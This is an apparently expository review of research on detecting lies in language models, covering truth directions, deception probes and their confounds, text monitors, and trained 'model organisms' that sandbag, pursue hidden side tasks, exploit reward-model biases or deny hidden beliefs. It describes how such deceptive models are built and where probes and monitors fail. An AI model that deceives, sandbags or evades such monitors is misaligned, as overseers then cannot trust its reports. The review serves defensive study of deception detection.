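Ghosh's finding that truth readings follow the persona seems to conflict with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, in which light role-play changed what models said but hardly changed what they represented as true. The studies' different measurements may explain part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues measured shifts relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, so a shift in all falsehoods would not count. Asking the model for a verdict could also matter. Poulis and colleagues found that putting a question before a statement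 changes the truth direction, and readings taken when a model is about to give a verdict may partly reflect that verdict.

The two studies agree more closely on what causes the answers. In both, the persona seems to affect what the model says mainly through something other than the truth direction. In one study, the answers changed while the truth readings mostly stayed the same. In the other, both changed, but most of the change in the answers remained after the truth directions were removed.

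The difference still matters for lie detection, because a reading that follows the persona can't flag the character's false claims. A reading can be useful without causing the answer, just as a barometer can help predict a storm without causing it. But when the reading and the answer have separate causes, a new prompt or further training can change how they relate, so a developer would have to check the detector again in each new setting.

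### Pushing a model where it never goes

Even a large effect with a good control may not show how the model normally works. In the toy example with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), steering moved a false statement to (1, −1), a point that no sentence produces. The later layers still compute a score there, but that combination never occurred in training, so the model may respond differently than it does to any real text. Marks and Tegmark's shifts are less prone to this problem than arbitrary multiples of a direction, because θ is no longer than the natural gap between average true and false statements. But they also applied θ to a new kind of statement, where the gap may be different.

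An intervention can also mislead in a subtler way, by activating a part of the model that normally has no role in the behavior. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for a form of patching that copies only the component along one direction.

Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would answer "TRUE" if it were positive. The model normally decides using other activations, so neither entry has any effect on its answers. A researcher copies the component along (1, 1) from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0). The calculation, with u = (1, 1)/√2, is

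difference in component: u·(1, 0) − u·(−1, 0) = √2

patched activation: (−1, 0) + √2·u = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the model answers "TRUE". The direction combines an entry that carries truth but doesn't affect the answer with one that could control the answer but never varies without the intervention. This makes it seem that the experiment has found a single direction that does both. Copying both entries completely would expose the mistake. The false statement would become (1, 0), and the answer would not change because the second entry would still be 0.

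Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real models, on tasks like recalling facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree mostly about how often the problem occurs and what to call it.

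Directions that researchers fit specifically to change the output are the most likely to include a dormant component, because the fitting favors any component that controls the answer, dormant or not. Yu and colleagues found their cones this way. The difference of means is safer. In the example it is (2, 0), where the second entry is zero because the dormant entry has the same average for true and false statements.

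### When removal changes nothing

A null result doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction. If several directions carry the same information, removing one may not change the answer, as the model that adds its two entries illustrates. The general directions that Ying and colleagues found by erasing one after another appear to carry the same information, so ablating a single truth direction could leave the model with plenty of information about truth.

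In Ghosh's experiment, the persona's effect might pass through truth-related information that the ablated directions don't include, or that isn't linear at all. Choosing the wrong direction can also hide an effect. With the same training statements and model, Marks and Tegmark's false-to-true effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means, although both probes were accurate. A stronger test would remove directions one after another until no new probe could recover truth, check that the model still answered other questions normally, and then measure the persona's effect again. If the effect remained, copies of the truth information along other linear directions could not explain it.

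### A liar can use the truth too

Even if an experiment avoided all these problems and established that a chatbot relies on its representation of whether a car has been in a collision, the result would not show whether the chatbot is honest. It would need this information either to answer a buyer correctly or to detect when there is a collision to hide.

Steering the representation can even make the crooked chatbot look as if it doesn't use the information. Before the intervention, both chatbots represent that the car was in a collision, which the honest one admits and the crooked one denies. A researcher then pushes both representations toward "no collision". The honest chatbot now says there were no accidents, which is false but matches what it represents. The crooked one no longer represents a collision that it would need to hide, so it gives the same denial as before, even though it used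 the representation both times. Evidence that a model uses a truth direction therefore helps explain how it produces answers, but is compatible with either an honest or a deceptive motive.

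## Do deception probes detect deception or its setting?

Researchers can train a probe to tell deceptive replies from honest ones instead of probing for truth. But chatbots seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers give them a reason, such as an instruction to lie, a role or pressure. A model's activations for its reply depend on all the preceding text, including the prompt. If most lies follow one kind of prompt and most honest replies follow another, a probe can score well just by recognizing the kind of prompt.

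Suppose, for example, that a model receives 100 prompts that pressure it to lie and 100 neutral ones. It lies in reply to 80 of the pressured prompts and 5 of the neutral ones. A detector that flags every reply to a pressured prompt catches 80 of the 85 lies and wrongly flags 20 of the 115 honest replies. When a detector gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is

(1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest replies flagged) / 2

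which here is (1 + 0.941 − 0.174) / 2 = 0.88. That looks respectable. Yet among the pressured prompts alone, the detector gives lies and honest replies the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, and the same goes for the neutral prompts.

### Training on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two simple datasets, one of replies in role-play scenarios and one of instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how instruction pairs work. The researchers write a factual statement into the model's reply twice, once after "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same sentence with "a deceptive person" in place of "an honest person". They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but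 not whether "largest" or "smallest" comes next.

The probe therefore can't use the words of the reply or the truth of the statement. Only the instruction differs, and it also determines the label. Tests on this data thus can't show whether a probe detects an intention to deceive or the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

The evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive comes from their transfer to new situations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in quite different situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the AUROCs were above 0.96. Something the probes learned from sentences on topics such as whales evidently carries over to these situations.

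The probe could still be detecting a representation that the situation involves deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The forum post *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports that the probe fires far less on ordinary replies unrelated to deception. A deception monitor should do this, but a detector of deception-related situations would do it too, and Al Zami and colleagues list this probe among those that responded to such situations. Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes fired on completely honest replies. They also cite Levy, who found in 2024 that similar classifiers mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

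### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset, FIBS, to try to prevent probes from using the setting as a clue to deception. It contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Each conversation's label depends on the last reply.

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
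|---|---|---|
| honest | "Yes" | honest |
| honest | "No" | lie |
| deceptive | "Yes" | lie |
| deceptive | "No" | honest |

A probe that detects only the pressure to deceive in the first answer classifies half of these correctly, as does one that detects only "Yes" or "No". Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for length and number of messages. Where models wrote their own lies, the researchers added text from other sources to those families so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship.

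They often use a similar idea at test time. After the reply being tested, they write "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer to a follow-up question, and subtract one probe score from the other. Suppose a tense scenario adds 5 to every score. If the two answers would otherwise score 3 and 1, they score 8 and 6, and the difference is still 2. Subtracting removes any effect the setting has equally on both answers, but not an effect that depends on the answer.

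The main test involves agents, models that use tools over many steps. Each agent has an ordinary task, and in some runs it also has instructions to complete a hidden side task. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, the best probes had these AUROCs for steps taken after the agent began the side task:

| | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
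| BashArena (628 main tasks) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors are language models that read the agent's actions and rate how suspicious each step is. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as a monitor.

The negative cases include steps that the agent took before starting the side task. Its instructions already mentioned that task, so a probe that reacted only to the instructions would wrongly flag these steps. This is a useful control, but the negative cases also include every step of the honest runs, which the same probe would classify correctly. Calculating AUROC only within side-task runs would separate the effect of the agent's actions from that of its instructions.

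The comparison with text monitors favors the probes. The monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, while the probes read activations that can carry information from earlier in the agent's context. Monitors from commercial providers, including Claude Opus 5.5, did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers blocked requests, so the test doesn't show how probes compare with the most capable text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the 1% thresholds on the same steps they tested on, which a developer monitoring new agents can't do.

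Another test keeps the prompt fixed. The researchers selected exam questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one reply that followed the hint and one that didn't. The probe then had to classify the model's claim that it would have given the same answer without the hint as true or false. The best probes scored close to 1 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and larger ones, and they couldn't have relied on differences in the prompt because both replies had the same one. But they could have been detecting whether the answer matched the hint. The model's own probabilities for admitting or denying the hint's influence also separated the replies about as well as a probe.

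Another test involved no pressure. Models developed in China make false statements on some politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these answers from truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, another language model had labeled the answers from their text, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so the probes might have recognized official phrasing rather than deception. The test matters most to a developer whose only available models share the same censorship, since those models would not flag the false answers.

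The probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as training data increased, up to the full dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of FIBS is artificial. In November, FAR.AI, which created FIBS, followed up with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic set of realistic agent scenarios from several fields. It is used to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on larger models.

### Different probes for different lies

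Probes trained on narrower data seem to detect a narrower range of deception. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 from 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. Probes trained on the same kind of data had transferred well to insider trading.

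To find the cause, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four choices, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They did the same on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens of the reply | 0.6% | 0.3% |

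They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But a probe that only detected its training prompt would also depend mostly on the choice of prompt, so the percentages fit both explanations.

If each instruction captures a different intention, different instructions should work best for different lies. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 instruction pairs, 16 for kinds of deception such as bluffing, forgery and half-truths, and 7 for behavior that isn't deceptive, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the 23 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with an instruction about being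 dishonest under pressure. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.985, in a game where the model has to convince someone of a falsehood.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe suited to it. The 0.797 figure overstates the benefit, because they picked each winning probe using the test results. If the 23 probes were equally good and their scores on a dataset differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would average 1.93 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the winner would then appear to add almost 0.10, close to the reported gain of 0.108 over the default pair. The recommendation is better supported by a test on synthetic data, in which the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance and matched probes often beat the default.

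In nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of that dataset also separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Such a probe can use any difference between the dataset's lies and honest replies, including differences in the prompts that produced them.

### Lies that failed

The clearest evidence that a probe was responding to the prompt comes from models that were told to lie but told the truth. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gave factual questions to Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. One system prompt asked for honest answers and another for deliberately false ones. Probes applied to the last token of the answer had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new questions. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model answered correctly. Kumar scored those correct answers separately.

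| Model | Answer false, as instructed | Answer correct, despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe flags correct answers as readily as false ones when they follow the deceptive prompt, so it can't be responding to falsehood. Kumar allows that it may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but thinks the result fits better with a probe that recognizes the prompt. A model that ignored the instruction would have had no such intention. A researcher could test this by telling a model that another assistant has orders to lie, then asking the model to answer truthfully itself. If the probe still fired, it would be reacting to the mention of deception.

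Kumar also trained probes on role-play in which the character has to deceive, and on MASK examples where the answer contradicts the model's belief. Each probe did almost perfectly on its own dataset but transferred poorly.

| Training data | Test data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to lie | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructions to lie | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructions to lie | 0.874 | 0.774 |
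| Role-play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructions to lie | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

The instruction-trained probe's AUROC of 0.147 becomes 0.853 if its scores are reversed, so the probe responds to something that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other. That could easily be a property of the prompts, since the same property can accompany different labels in different datasets. Kumar infers that larger models represent different kinds of deception in increasingly separate regions, but separate regions would give an AUROC near 0.5.

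To check whether the probes had used the wrong layer, Kumar retrained them at the best layer for the test data. Kumar reports that the average for the 27-billion-parameter model barely changed, from 0.602 to 0.574. But the six scores in the right-hand column above average 0.418, so the results are inconsistent and the check needs repeating.

### Whether these results rule out a single direction

Kumar also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction. Probes restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five components reached 0.91 to 0.99.

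This doesn't support the conclusion, because every linear probe scores activations along a single direction, w. The full probes' AUROCs of 0.998 or more therefore show that one direction is enough to separate the two classes almost perfectly within one dataset. The first principal component can miss that direction, as an example with four invented activations shows.

| Activation | Label | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) |
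|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | deceptive | 10 | 1 |
| (−10, 1) | deceptive | −10 | 1 |
| (10, −1) | honest | 10 | −1 |
| (−10, −1) | honest | −10 | −1 |

Most of the variation is in the first entry, perhaps because of topic, so the first principal component is (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The direction (0, 1) separates the classes perfectly. A probe trained on five components also combines them into a single direction, so its higher score means that a direction other than the one with the most variation separates the classes better.

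A second test has a similar problem. Kumar subtracted honest activations from deceptive ones and tested whether the differences extend further along some direction than expected by chance. For comparison, Kumar randomly flipped the signs of these differences. But flipping a difference vector d to −d doesn't change its length along any line, so the comparison set is spread out about as much as the original, whatever the geometry. No component passed the test, and the strongest were 0.80 to 1.00 times the threshold.

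The poor transfer is better evidence against the idea that a single direction represents every kind of deception. But two probes can fail on each other's data even when they could share a direction, if neither has found it, as happened with affirmative and negated statements.

Kumar's test of uncertainty is more convincing. If a model is less sure of its next word when it lies, a probe might detect only that uncertainty. The correlation between probe scores and the spread of the model's predictions was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the scores that this spread could explain lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. The probes were therefore not just detecting uncertainty, but the test does not rule out that they were detecting differences between prompts.

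### Lying like a pirate

Changing the style of an answer should not affect a deception detector. Kumar asked models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, robot and poet, and applied probes trained on plain answers. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar attributes the drop to the probes having learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, which the larger models overwrote because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

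When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes did well on the other four. The added styles may not explain all of the improvement for the 27-billion-parameter model, because the new experiment also used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and even the probe trained only on plain answers did much better at layer 34. The table gives averages for the four unseen styles.

| | 4B | 27B |
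|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the larger model, most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and varied training data added 0.062. The collapse at 27 billion parameters may be due more to the use of layer 27 than to the model's size. The smaller model's plain probe also improved between the experiments, and Kumar does not explain why.

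The styled answers still followed an honest or a deceptive system prompt. A probe could therefore get the same high scores by recognizing these prompts, regardless of style, instead of detecting deception.

### When the wording gives the lie away

The reply itself can also reveal the label. For the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues counted how often Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowing the answer. Denials made up 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, in which the model mostly said that it knew the answer. A detector that flags every denial, without reading a single activation, has an AUROC of

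(1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) / 2 = 0.916

This undermines any probe that scores about 0.9 on the dataset. Al Zami and colleagues derived one of the directions they tested from role-play. They had the model play characters who deny things they know, along with honest characters, and subtracted the average activation of the honest ones from that of the deniers. The resulting direction detected denials, whether or not they were honest. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the replies in which the model honestly claimed to know.

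They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On this subset, the three main role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, which still seems well above chance.

To estimate chance performance, Al Zami and colleagues scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions. The middle 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.733, so the role-play directions did no better than high-scoring random ones. The usual formula for sampling error, which assumes that scores are unrelated to labels, would put the upper limit for 78 lies and 112 honest replies at about 0.58. The actual limit is probably higher because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. If the activations for those questions differ strongly along a few directions, many random directions will capture part of that difference. On the full dataset,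 the upper limit for random directions was 0.926.

What makes one of these identical sentences a lie is that the model knows the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that represents knowing:

1. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, about private, unrecorded details of real places.
2. They asked the model whether it knew each answer, using the benchmark's own template.
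3. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question.
4. They subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

The replies were the same on both sides, so their wording could not contribute to the difference. The table compares this knowledge direction with random directions on identically worded replies.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
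|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is clear for Mistral and marginal for Qwen. Llama's 95% interval, 0.728 to 0.852, just includes the random limit. Gemma had only 34 lies, too few to draw a conclusion.

The questions remain a possible confound, because a simple text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. A second, more closely matched set lowered this to 86% and gave almost the same direction, but the test replies still answered different questions. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs did about as well on Llama's identical replies, with an AUROC of 0.779, so the special construction may not have been necessary.

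On the full dataset, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.865 for Llama. This fell to 0.349 when Al Zami and colleagues removed the component that responds to the words of a denial. Like a truth probe, a measure of what the model knows can't identify lies without some information about the reply.

### What reading the text can achieve

A probe's score means little without the score of a detector that reads only the text. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim made this comparison in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the paper compared a text monitor with and without an instruction-pair probe, and found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Kumar calls the advantage of reading activations in that work modest.

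The probes' advantage over a reader of the text depends on how good that reader is. Kumar's text baseline, which weighs how often each word appears, has an AUROC of about 0.5, so the probes lead it by 0.44 to 0.52. Word frequencies can't show that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia. In 59% to 71% of the deceptive cases, the model did answer falsely, and a reader who knew every answer would catch these. If the honest answers were all correct, the formula for a two-score detector gives this reader an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86. The probes' advantage would then be less than half as large, and what remained would come from cases in which the model was told to lie and didn't.

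Asking the model is another low-compute alternative. In a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest, the best method with access to activations based its score on the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues ran their own detector, the sum of a role-play direction and the knowledge direction, on the competition datasets they could read. They calculated that it would have placed 16th among the 30 published entries, while a plain instruction-pair probe would have placed 5th. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes beat the model's own report at catching hidden side tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate, but not at catching hidden goals instilled by training. Cooney, Africa and Irving found that probes do much worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were prompted to tell.

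### Controls for a fair test

A developer who wants to test a detector on the used-car chatbot could start by varying the car's record and the chatbot's reply separately.

| Record | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| collision | "No accidents" | lie |
| no collision | "No accidents" | honest |
| collision | "It was in a collision" | honest |
| no collision | "It was in a collision" | lie |

With equal numbers in each row, neither the record nor the wording predicts the label on its own. The chatbot will rarely invent a collision, so the developer may have to write some of those replies. If she does, she should also write some of the replies in the other rows, or the detector can learn to tell who wrote the text. The instructions should be the same in all four rows, or at least vary independently of the label.

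Lies and honest replies should also come from the same model. If a chatbot trained to deceive supplies all the lies and the original version supplies all the honest replies, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the effects of the extra training. Al Zami and colleagues ran a related check on models trained to lie by also passing every transcript through the original model. If a detector separates the lies from the honest replies there too, the text alone is enough to distinguish them.

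The developer then needs to compare the detector with three baselines on the same replies: a capable language model that sees the record and the instructions, the chatbot's own answer to a direct question, and many random directions. In this example, a reader with the record would catch every lie, so a probe could at most do the same job with less compute. To show that activations contain information the text doesn't, the developer needs to test the probe on lies about facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as whether the chatbot knows an answer.

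She should choose the layer, the follow-up question and the threshold before looking at the test data, and hold out whole settings and styles for testing. The test should include harmless fiction, role-play and honest conversations about lying, because these will be far more common than real deception when the monitor is in use. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. When Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs to flag 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

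## How do we know that a test case is a lie?

To report that a detector catches 47% of lies, a tester must already know which replies in the test are lies. That requires knowing what the model believed when it replied, because a false reply isn't a lie if the model believed it. Finding out what the model believed is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and Africa, who worked with Geoffrey Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, point out that this circularity restricts test sets to lies that some method can already expose, so a detector may do better on the test than it would in use.

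Wrong labels distort the results further. Suppose a test has 100 true replies labeled honest and 100 false replies labeled as lies, but the model believed 30 of the false ones.

| Detector | "Lies" flagged | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lie detector | 70 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.85 |
| Detector of false statements | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 |

The detector that ignores belief gets the better score.

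### Four ways to find out what a model believes

The usual method is neutral questioning, which counts a wrong answer under pressure as a lie if the model answered correctly without pressure. Smith and colleagues object that the pressure may also have changed the model's belief. The method can also mistake guesses for lies, since a model guessing at random between two options will be right without pressure and wrong under it a quarter of the time. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, reduced this risk by sampling 20 neutral answers and requiring at least 75% of them to be right. A model guessing this way would pass that test about 2% of the time.

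The answer key can also be wrong. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics from the WMDP dataset. Cooney and Africa had a language model check WMDP, and it flagged 30% of the questions as having a wrong marked answer, several defensible answers or no correct answer. Spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate. Among the benchmark's samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the checker disputed the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Ambiguous questions could explain the difference, since a model's answers to them are the most likely to vary by chance.

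Researchers can also challenge an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" A model that made a random slip should correct it, while one committed to a lie should repeat it. But a model that sincerely believes a falsehood will repeat it too, and an agreeable model may withdraw something true. Wang and colleagues tried a less direct challenge on a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 they had trained to do badly on math problems unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model write the user's next message. This imagined user called the solution wrong after 77% of incorrect solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. If half of the solutions were incorrect, only 66% of these complaints would be justified. Showing the model its solutions as quoted text and asking whether they contained false statements worked better, with an AUROC of 0.87. Wang and colleagues consider this significant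 but not definitive evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong.

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be correct can expose a test case mislabeled as a lie. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own answers this way. When two of the models rated answers again in a fresh conversation, those that a monitor had flagged as deceptive averaged 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. These models seem to have known that many of the flagged answers were false. Some Liars' Bench models were trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue, such as a female name, appears in the prompt. Among these, a Gemma model gave its false answers a much higher average rating, 0.844, and a Qwen model gave 0.866. They may have come to believe their false answers, in which case the answers aren't lies. But they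 gave the ratings in the same response as the answers, so the training could also have taught them to lie about what they believe.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes state a belief there. When asked whether the user is male or female, one of Cooney and Africa's models writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, and then denies it. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the same reply as the lie. However, training shapes reasoning as well as answers, so a model could learn to write "I know the user is female" as automatically as another learns to give a wrong answer. This evidence is also unavailable for the many models that write no reasoning.

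The remaining method is to set a task that depends on the belief without mentioning it. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the same model writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. A habit of denying knowledge of the user's gender wouldn't produce this ending, but a narrow habit of using feminine endings would, so researchers need varied tasks. These tasks also rarely require the belief, so a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

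All this evidence comes from a different moment than the lie, except for reasoning written in the same reply. Wang and colleagues accept this and count a false answer as a lie if the model would recognize it as false in most contexts, even if it doesn't while answering. Cooney and Africa require the model to know its answer is false in the context where it lies, because a detector can't find a signal of lying in the activations if the model has no sense that it is lying.

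### What earlier test models were shown to believe

Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave badly. Cooney and Africa surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights. Researchers built most of them for auditing exercises, which require only that the model behave as intended.

| Family | Trained behavior | Evidence of belief |
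|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | none beyond the behavior |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | the same, with distracting habits added | none beyond the behavior |
| AuditBench | 14 hidden behaviors, with training against confessing | none beyond the behavior |
| Taboo | gives hints about a secret word but never says it | the hints identify a word absent from the training data |
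| Secret Side Constraint | obeys an encoded instruction and denies being able to read it | obeying requires decoding |
| Soft-Trigger | answers wrongly when a cue appears | works with cues absent from the training data |
| Gender Secret | assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | answers to new questions fit the assumed gender |

Cooney and Africa don't think there is enough evidence of belief in any of these families to test whether a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes. The Taboo and Secret Side Constraint models might have learned a mapping from inputs to outputs without representing the secret. The Soft-Trigger cues come in groups of related phrases, so a model could extend a habit to new phrases without deciding to deceive. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, but Taylor and colleagues, who built the sandbagging models, wrote that the models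 "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

Gender Secret has the best evidence that its test cases are lies, but even that evidence weakened when Cooney and Africa gave the models new tasks. The original model that was supposed to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench version trained to assume a male user did so only 49% of the time.

The survey found stronger evidence for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained at Anthropic and whose weights are not public. According to Wang and colleagues, its training documents listed 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also exploited others that this training had left out. A general goal of pleasing reward models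 would explain this behavior, which 47 separate habits would not. But Wang and colleagues are unsure how well the model understands its own goal, so its denials may not all be lies.

Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many test models, is particularly poor at describing itself. With no special training, it wrongly answered "yes" to 4 of Cooney and Africa's 22 questions about itself, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. In another set of questions, it falsely confessed to four AuditBench behaviors 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a model can't report accurately on itself, a false denial from a version with a hidden goal may be a mistake rather than a lie.

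### Thirteen models that write down what they hide

Cooney and Africa therefore trained models that state the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. They used seven designs:

- Four adapt AuditBench behaviors. One avoids giving help that could increase animal suffering, one praises work uncritically when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, one invents citations about AI safety, and one subtly favors itself over rival models.
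- Two assume that the user is female or male and adjust their answers to fit.
- One deliberately makes mistakes on math questions in English but not in other languages.

For each design, Cooney and Africa wrote a system prompt that told the model to reason openly about the behavior and deny it in the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions, the base model answered them with this prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the results. They then fine-tuned the model to reply the same way without the prompt. They did this with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 resulting models didn't lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13.

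They removed any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. To check that the training had taught the models more than a way of reasoning, they tested some of them on tasks unlike the training questions. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the assumed gender in 60% of these tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The math models reasoned about making deliberate mistakes on 94% of new problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguises a calculation in words.

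This is better evidence than exists for most earlier models, but the new tasks covered only the six gender and math models. For the seven AuditBench models, the case for a hidden belief depends on reasoning that the models were trained to write.

### Four detectors and two kinds of lie

Cooney and Africa compared four detectors:

- The reasoning judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie.
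- The instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is new. After the reply, the researcher asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no". Its training data include lies that the model admits and lies that it denies, so the probe can't succeed just by repeating the model's answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use activations. The researcher asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the difference between the log-probabilities (logarithms of the model's probabilities) of "yes" and "no".

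The thresholds for the last three allow 1% of ordinary replies to trigger an alarm.

Cooney and Africa first tried the detectors on prompted lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then asked them again, once with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty and once with one of 64 encouraging lies. The lying prompts included pressure, role-play and plain instructions, and half also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

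Part of this trend for the judge may reflect which models write out their reasoning. Its four lowest scores, 0.52 to 0.60, were for Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't reason in writing before answering. Those with index scores are also among the least capable models in the group. The trend for the probes is harder to attribute to something other than capability. It fits the idea that more capable models represent their own dishonesty more clearly, but it applies only to lies that a prompt asked for.

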